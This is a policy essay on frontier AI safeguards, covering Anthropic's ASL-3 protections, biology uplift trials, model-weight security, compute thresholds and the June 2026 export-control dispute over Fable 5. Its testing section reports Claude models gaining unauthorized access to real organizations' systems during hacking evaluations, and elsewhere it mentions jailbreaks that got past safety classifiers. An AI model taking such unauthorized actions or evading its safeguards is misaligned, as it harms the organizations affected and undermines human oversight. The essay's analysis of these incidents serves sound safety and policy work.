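According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company acted early because it wanted to be ready before the safeguards were necessary and expected to need practice to get them right. To practice, it put the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 and paid outside researchers to try to get past them.

Anthropic switched the safeguards on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had passed the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

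Anthropic could not show that from its tests of Opus 4. In one trial, participants planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without the model averaged 25% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was only slightly below the acceptable limit. If the control group's true average had been 20%, well within the stated margin of 13 points, the ratio would have been above 3.

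Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as alarming, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some steps, but it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

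Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and left it under the older, lighter safeguards. Its ratio in the planning trial was 1.7, but its virology scores, 55% and 64%, were both in the range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic was somewhat unsure about both models and had to judge how much uncertainty was too much for the lighter safeguards.

The ASL-3 safeguards that users could notice were narrow. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic designed them to block sustained help with a weapons project rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also exempted some vetted organizations from the blocks. Slower monitoring systems searched for misuse that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards on many different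 questions.

Users could not see most of the security work. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to protect the model weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company would have more chance to notice. Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access. Anthropic did not design the controls to stop governments that target it specifically, or insiders who already have access.

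When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

### The laboratory trial

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners do this kind of laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Opus 4, all with their safety classifiers switched off.

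The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group they came from.

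Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though chance could explain that difference. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

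The low completion rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result therefore rules out the large effect the designers expected, but not a moderate one.

The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and did not require anyone to join the steps into one project.

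### The zone of ambiguity

The trial is some evidence that Opus 4 did not need its new safeguards against beginners. But Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic switched on those safeguards, and by then the company had stronger models. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial's co-author at METR reports that the results surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

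Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about how much biological risk its models pose. The models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, though, because answering questions about biology is different from doing it. Laboratory studies could settle the question, but stronger models are available before the studies finish.

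*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the evidence more ambiguous. It found that on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI outperformed beginners who had only the internet, and sometimes even experts. This result and the earlier one could both be right if models supply knowledge well but teach manual skills poorly. The danger would then depend on how much of a weapons project is manual work, and on whether attackers can hire someone or buy equipment to do it.

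If the evidence stays ambiguous, the testing that took six months in the earlier timeline never ends. The burden of proof then matters more than any test result, because a company that waits for proof of danger never switches its safeguard on, while one that keeps the safeguard until tests clear the model keeps it indefinitely.

Better tests would reduce the uncertainty. METR's author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests predict real ability. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for building a major biology benchmark, but it took a team of four over a year. The author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and still wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

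### What a deadline achieved

Anthropic might not have built the ASL-3 safeguards without a deadline. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required models to withstand jailbreaks once they reached the threshold.

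Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about false positives and decide who deserved an exemption. The cloud companies that also offer Claude had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they were motivated mainly by a public goal that the leadership supported, more than by the threat of having to stop training new models.

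Anthropic's more distant goals did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Staff understood the next levels of its policy to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

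The unreachable goal also put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have called for a pause that could have badly damaged the business. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not capable enough, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result.

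This is an insider's account of one company, by someone defending a decision to drop the distant goals. Other companies built similar classifiers for biological weapons, and they may have been responding to their own policies, to Anthropic's example or to the same test results. The higher levels were both further away and far more difficult than ASL-3, so the comparison cannot show whether staff would have worked hard towards a distant goal they thought they could reach.

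### Security that takes years

Protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments takes far longer than building a classifier. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

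RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 security was "currently not possible". It would require keeping the model weights on a completely isolated network and using eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3. Some of the measures could take five years, SecurityWeek reported. If a new model comes out every four months, a five-year project has to begin 15 models before the one it is meant to protect.

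RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for a company that may need several levels within a few years, which should identify the slowest measures and start them in parallel. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has tried to do this. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting, which a company cannot add at short notice. For example, chips with the necessary protections take years to develop, so a company has to influence the manufacturer during their design.

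The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, but it does not ask them to work at that level now. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends developing the tools without necessarily using them all, and points out that this would not in itself slow AI progress. Working under level 5 conditions is a heavy burden. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report on protecting research ideas, warns that the highest levels could require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

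IFP estimates that full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests building small pilot facilities first. These could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out after training to need the highest protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will not pay for this themselves, since each extra layer of security costs more while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

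It is also uncertain how much security the money would buy. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed more about the higher levels of security. Some thought that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Both groups would regard the new buildings as a waste, the first because they would be unnecessary and the second because they would be ineffective against such an operation.

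### The adaptation buffer

A company's safeguards protect people from a dangerous ability only while few others can offer it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner points out that the cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly after a frontier model first reaches it. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

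Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wants society to use this time to make attacks less damaging. Governments could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. They could also help power and water companies improve their defenses against hacking before attackers have the new tools. She offers these ideas as sketches rather than expert recommendations.

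Even if every developer's safeguards work, waiting for proof can leave a country unprepared when the buffer ends. Suppose the buffer lasts 24 months and the country needs 18 months to improve its disease monitoring. If officials start at once, they finish six months before the ability becomes widely available, but if they first wait a year for a laboratory trial, they finish six months too late.

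Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by letting people start preparing sooner, and modest delays to the release of open models lengthen it by postponing the date when everyone has the ability. Toner supports such delays but opposes indefinite efforts to keep an ability from spreading. As the necessary computing power shrank, officials would have to monitor more people and would be less able to do it well.

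Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for help with known pathogens. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that AI could provide this help by then, at least to beginners. That doubt weakens the case for her proposals less than the case for a block on users, because disease monitoring and stockpiles would also help in a natural pandemic. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and she does not expect adaptation to work against AI systems that escape human control.

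### Precautions during testing

A model can also do harm before its developer has chosen safeguards for its release, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

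In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic then found a fourth incident of its own, which its first search of 141,000 test records had missed. It widened the search to 481 million records and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

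Switching on the public safeguards earlier would not have prevented these incidents, because the testers had deliberately turned them off. Testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The tests lacked adequate containment, meaning measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test. The British case shows that testers cannot always isolate a model, so those who allow internet access also need to limit and supervise how the model uses it.

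Containment has to be in place before the first test, because testers need the test to find out whether a model is dangerous. Containment affects users only if it delays the release. The incidents are therefore a strong reason to take precautions before release, but no reason to block more of the public's requests. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents independently, with access to staff and test records.

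### Objections to preparing early

A safeguard designed in advance may fit the wrong threat. ASL-3 was aimed mainly at people with basic training. A year later, Anthropic was also worried about well-funded groups, and its narrow classifiers no longer seemed enough for Fable 5. Anthropic could still reuse some of the earlier work. It retrained the same type of classifier for the new purpose and later used a similar design for cybersecurity.

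This objection applies most strongly to building safeguards, especially ones that are hard to change later. Under the SL5 draft, the construction standard for a secure facility depends on whether the company is guarding only against theft of the weights or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas. A company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild. Blocking users' requests is also hard to justify if the safeguard addresses the wrong threat. But the objection barely applies to research, because research is how a company finds out which threat to prepare for.

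Early preparation can also divert effort from better measures. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting the weights led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure against all kinds of attack. This objection applies to researching and building a safeguard, which need the same engineers as other measures. It also applies to switching the safeguard on if it then needs constant maintenance, as the classifiers do. A company can limit the problem by starting early only on measures that have long lead times or would be useful against several threats.

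Finally, a temporary precaution may become permanent. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of nuclear weapons control, which has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Research does not carry this risk, since a company can shelve the results. Building a safeguard carries some of it, because an organization that has paid for a secure facility will want to use it. The objection applies most strongly to switching a safeguard on.

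Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 partly supports this. The company said that it might remove the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the evidence never became clear enough, and Anthropic was still applying and improving them in February 2026. By then it had more capable models, so keeping the safeguards may have been right. Even so, a promise to remove safeguards after testing means little if the tests cannot show that a model is below the threshold.

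A company could instead set a date on which the safeguard lapses unless it makes a new case for keeping it. It can also loosen a safeguard without removing it, as Anthropic did with the biology and cybersecurity blocks in August and September 2026. Toner's buffer suggests reviewing a block on one company's model once freely available models offer the same help, because the block then gives little protection and the company needs another reason to keep it.

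## The case for the same rules for every frontier model

When tests cannot show how dangerous a model is, a government can apply the same rules to every frontier model, whatever its test results. Supporters argue that risk assessments are too unreliable to base safeguards on, that companies grade their own models leniently, that careful companies lose business to careless ones, and that simple rules are cheaper to enforce. These are good reasons to make every company test its models and report the results, but weaker reasons to make them all block the same requests.

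### Unreliable tests

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. They therefore wanted regulation to cover every model that could plausibly have such abilities, even without proof. Every developer would assess its model, but safeguards would depend on the results. A model could be released without restrictions, released with safeguards or withheld.

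Whether unreliable tests justify identical safeguards depends on how much damage a missed danger could do. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of ten models, one much more dangerous than the others. It compares using the $1 billion safeguard only on the dangerous model, which requires a perfect test, with using it on all ten.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Net gain, dangerous model only | Net gain, all ten models | Uniform safeguards are better if |
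|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $3 billion | −$5.6 billion | Never |
| $10 trillion | $39 billion | $33.6 billion | The test misses the dangerous model more than 14% of the time |
| $100 trillion | $399 billion | $426 billion | Always |

The 14% comes from comparing the two gains in the middle row. If the test has a chance m of missing the dangerous model, tailoring gains an expected 39 × (1 − m) billion dollars, which falls below the $33.6 billion gain from uniform safeguards when m passes 0.14. Tests of frontier models may well miss more often than that. The large laboratory trial with beginners would have missed a doubling of their odds of success 64% of the time. The argument for uniform safeguards is therefore strong for dangers on the scale of a severe pandemic. With a $1 trillion loss, it fails at any miss rate, because even a test that never finds anything gives a better result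 than safeguarding all ten models.

A developer can also tailor safeguards cautiously by treating a model as dangerous until tests clear it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Unreliable tests then lead to too many safeguards instead of too few, and clearly weaker models still don't need the extra safeguards. This approach works only if the company is honest about which models its tests have cleared.

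### Companies that grade their own models

There is reason to doubt that every company will judge the risks of its own models impartially. Even at Anthropic, which advertises its caution, Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds for stricter safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and that a government body would have to license frontier models or penalize companies that broke the rules.

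An outside assessor would take the decision away from the company, as identical safeguards would, and could still distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. But if each company writes its own thresholds, the assessor can confirm that the company followed them but not that they were strict enough. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a motive to be lenient.

Lenient grading is a good argument for common tests and thresholds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a committee with members from Chinese technology companies and foreign universities, recommends coordinating evaluations so that people can compare the results. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. But it still recommends matching responses to the danger, with quick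 containment for common harms and tests before release for harms that would be hard to reverse.

### A floor under competition

A company that protects the public at its own expense may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to block a risky kind of request. If only one blocks, it loses $300 million in business, of which its rival gains $200 million. If both block, customers can't switch to the other company, and each company loses $100 million. Each company that blocks also reduces both companies' expected losses from an attack by $80 million, because an attack would bring lawsuits and new restrictions on the whole industry.

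If both companies block, each gains $60 million (160 − 100). If only one blocks, it loses $220 million and its rival gains $280 million (200 + 80). Each company earns more by not blocking, whatever the other does, so neither blocks and neither gains anything. A law requiring both to block would leave each $60 million better off.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which helps it find and fix jailbreaks, "carries real costs for us with customers". The company also gave up its implied promise to pause, partly because competitors would not have paused. Nobody has published a measurement of how much business a safeguard costs a company.

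A floor protects careful companies only from competitors that must also follow it. An American law would not stop a biologist from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, and a strict American block might encourage it. A floor can also favor large companies over small ones, since a compliance team that a large company can easily afford could consume a startup's budget. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made this objection in October to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

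Companies can compete on equal terms without having identical safeguards. If every company has to add safeguards to any model that passes a given test, a careful company no longer loses customers by doing so, and no company has to restrict a model that falls well short of passing.

### Rules and standards

The argument that simple rules take less work to enforce has a long history in law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by whether someone decides what the law requires before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because legislators chose the number in advance, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. A rule takes more work to write but less to use, since drivers don't have to guess what a court would think and courts don't have to work out what was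 unreasonable in each case.

A detailed rule costs more to write than a vague standard but less to apply, so it saves money if it is applied often. Suppose a regulator can spend $20 million writing a rule and $100,000 applying it to each new model, or $2 million writing a standard and $1 million applying it to each model. The rule is cheaper after 20 models. If a dozen developers each release three models a year, they will reach 20 in about seven months. But while a speed limit can last for decades, a regulator may have to rewrite an AI rule before it has been applied to 20 models.

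Kaplow's other argument for rules is that people are more likely to comply when they can cheaply find out beforehand what the law demands. This matters to a company planning a release, because building a safeguard may take a year. A standard also gives a company more opportunity to exaggerate its costs when arguing about what is reasonable, because the company knows those costs better than the regulator does.

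None of this shows that the rule has to be the same for every model. Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from how simple or complex a law is. Legislators can set different speed limits for motorways and school streets, which is a tailored rule, or require everyone to drive with reasonable care, which is a uniform standard. A regulator could likewise publish a list of tests and the safeguards required for each result. Companies would then know in advance what to do, even though their safeguards would differ.

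### What current laws make uniform

A government can impose two kinds of uniform duty. Duties of process require a company to gather information or share it with the public, for example by testing a model, publishing a plan or reporting an accident. The other kind requires protective measures, which limit what people can do with the model, for example by blocking requests or delaying the release. An unnecessary report takes up some of the company's staff time, but blocking requests unnecessarily also keeps users from getting answers.

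Current laws mostly impose duties of process, and leave the protective measures to vary:

| Law or agreement | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Same for all | Varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Models presumed risky above 10^25 training operations, and others the European Commission designates | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | How a company reduces the risks it finds |
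| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Thresholds and safeguards |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Thresholds and safeguards |
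| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Safeguards |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 | Safeguards |

The European Union goes furthest towards protective measures, since the AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, not just describe them. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Under its safety chapter, every signatory commits to setting its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and not releasing a model that exceeds it. A company can also argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the compute threshold.

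California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The New York law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

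The Accord brings auditors in sooner, but only by agreement. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards are set.

These laws scale their requirements to the size of the company, the computing power used to train the model and the risks that the company finds. Revenue is a sensible measure of which companies can afford the paperwork but a poor measure of danger. A startup with little revenue could train a dangerous model, and this would become more likely if training such models became cheaper.

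### Where a compute threshold goes wrong

A training-compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a given number of arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate how many operations a model will need before training starts. For a common type of language model, the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

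A compute threshold is attractive because nobody has to test a model to apply it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous. They expected regulators to refine the threshold, because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. Its writer feared that this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring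 large computing clusters.

California's threshold may still cover the most capable models. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Fable and Mythos having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the threshold covers the leading models but not some that are only slightly less capable.

The threshold is also wrong in the other direction when it covers a large model that can do nothing dangerous. Companies can use a lot of computing power to train a model that turns out mediocre, and a model that led the field when it came out may be ordinary two years later. Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched by one that takes 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold would then cover the old model but not its equally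 capable successors.

Lowering the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check this because most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

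How low the compute threshold should be depends on what the rules require of models above it. Suppose that lowering it to 10^25 brings in 30 more models, two of them dangerous. If each model then needs a $2 million assessment, the change costs $60 million, or $30 million per dangerous model. If each needs a block that costs users $1 billion, the change costs $30 billion, or $15 billion per dangerous model. A low compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models companies must test, but a poor way to decide which requests they must block.

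Regulators could replace compute with a measure closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't account for the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could pose very different dangers.

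### The export controls of June 2026

Fable 5 was the first model released after the US government set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. An executive order of June 2 allowed developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Officials made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order, according to sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the June 9 release several times and that nobody had objected.

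On June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Officials told Axios they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks said chief executive Dario Amodei had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. According to the company, an official called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

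Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived soon after 5 p.m. It required a license before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and warned of civil and criminal penalties, Fortune (2026) reported. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it had cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too, as did the organizations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, for example by serial number.

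#### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported that the White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but it was unclear which organization had gained access or how. If that worry was well founded, the bypass of Fable 5 was only part of the government's case.

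An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeated the remark.

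Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. The government has not published that evaluation. The bureau had not consulted other departments as it does for a license, and Kessler said it did not have to.

#### Anthropic's reply

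Anthropic replied that the bypass had given users nothing they could not get from weaker models. The models that matched the bypass's most worrying result included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. Nearly 80 security experts and executives also asked for the controls to be lifted.

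Officials were worried about everything Mythos 5 could do if its public version's safeguards failed, and they told Fox Business that the bypass had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's comparison was narrower. It looked at what users had actually obtained through the bypass and found only routine defensive work. If Anthropic is right, the bypass was weak evidence that the safeguards would fail against something worse. According to Anthropic, the only source for this claim, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong.

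#### The legal basis and the end of the order

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue such an order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is hard to call access an export, because a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model. The department could reply that a foreign company might use enough answers to train a copy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but that requiring a license for every foreign person in the world was unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked which evaluation the order relied on.

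The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On June 30 he wrote that the models no longer needed a license, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

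By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also produced more false positives for programmers, though Anthropic did not say how many. If weaker models could already do what the bypass allowed, the classifier inconvenienced programmers while adding very little protection. It may have been more useful to Anthropic as a way of getting the order lifted.

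### What the order shows about uniform rules

A uniform rule can be too strict for anyone to meet. A requirement for perfect safeguards, for example, would in effect ban new models. Anthropic said that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but it also said that every safeguard in the industry has such flaws, and nobody has shown a safeguard without them.

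The bar that the anonymous official described to Axios is more workable because it covers only models at the level of Mythos or above. It is partly uniform and partly tailored, since it would apply to any company but exempt weaker models. But the official described it after the order, so Anthropic could not have planned for it. In Kaplow's terms, the government applied a standard and decided what it meant after the company had acted.

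More testing before release might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. But they had not agreed how serious a failure must be for the company to have to withdraw the model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

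A published procedure could also have required the government to state its evidence, let the company answer it and apply the same test to competitors. Several members of Congress complained about the lack of such rules, including Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, who objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool except one-off private orders, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*.

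The episode also supports better tailoring. The order singled out users by nationality, although the worry was hacking, which Anthropic's classifiers could at least partly detect. An order to block the reported technique, or to suspend the use of Fable 5 for cybersecurity until Anthropic had fixed the bypass, would have addressed the problem without taking the model away from students and accountants. It would have done less about the reported Chinese access to Mythos, but the government could have asked Anthropic to recheck the few organizations it allowed to use that model.

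A formal procedure can also delay urgent action. Officials acted within a day of Amazon's warning, and if the bypass had let attackers shut down a power grid, a month of hearings would have been far too slow. A law could allow an emergency order that lapses after a week or two unless the government shows evidence to a court. The June order lasted 18 days, and the public has still not seen the evidence for it.

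Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, but people disagree about what the government should have to prove. Under the company's draft federal bill, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Later in October, the company told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block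 risky* (2026).

The burden of proof matters more than the numbers in the draft. A biological attack could easily kill more than 50 people, but Anthropic itself could not say whether Mythos 5 would significantly help someone carry one out. In court, the government would probably lose if it had to prove that the model would help, and Anthropic would probably lose if it had to prove that the model would not. Putting the burden on developers would also stop any rival whose tests were just as ambiguous.

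## Tying safeguards to measured capability

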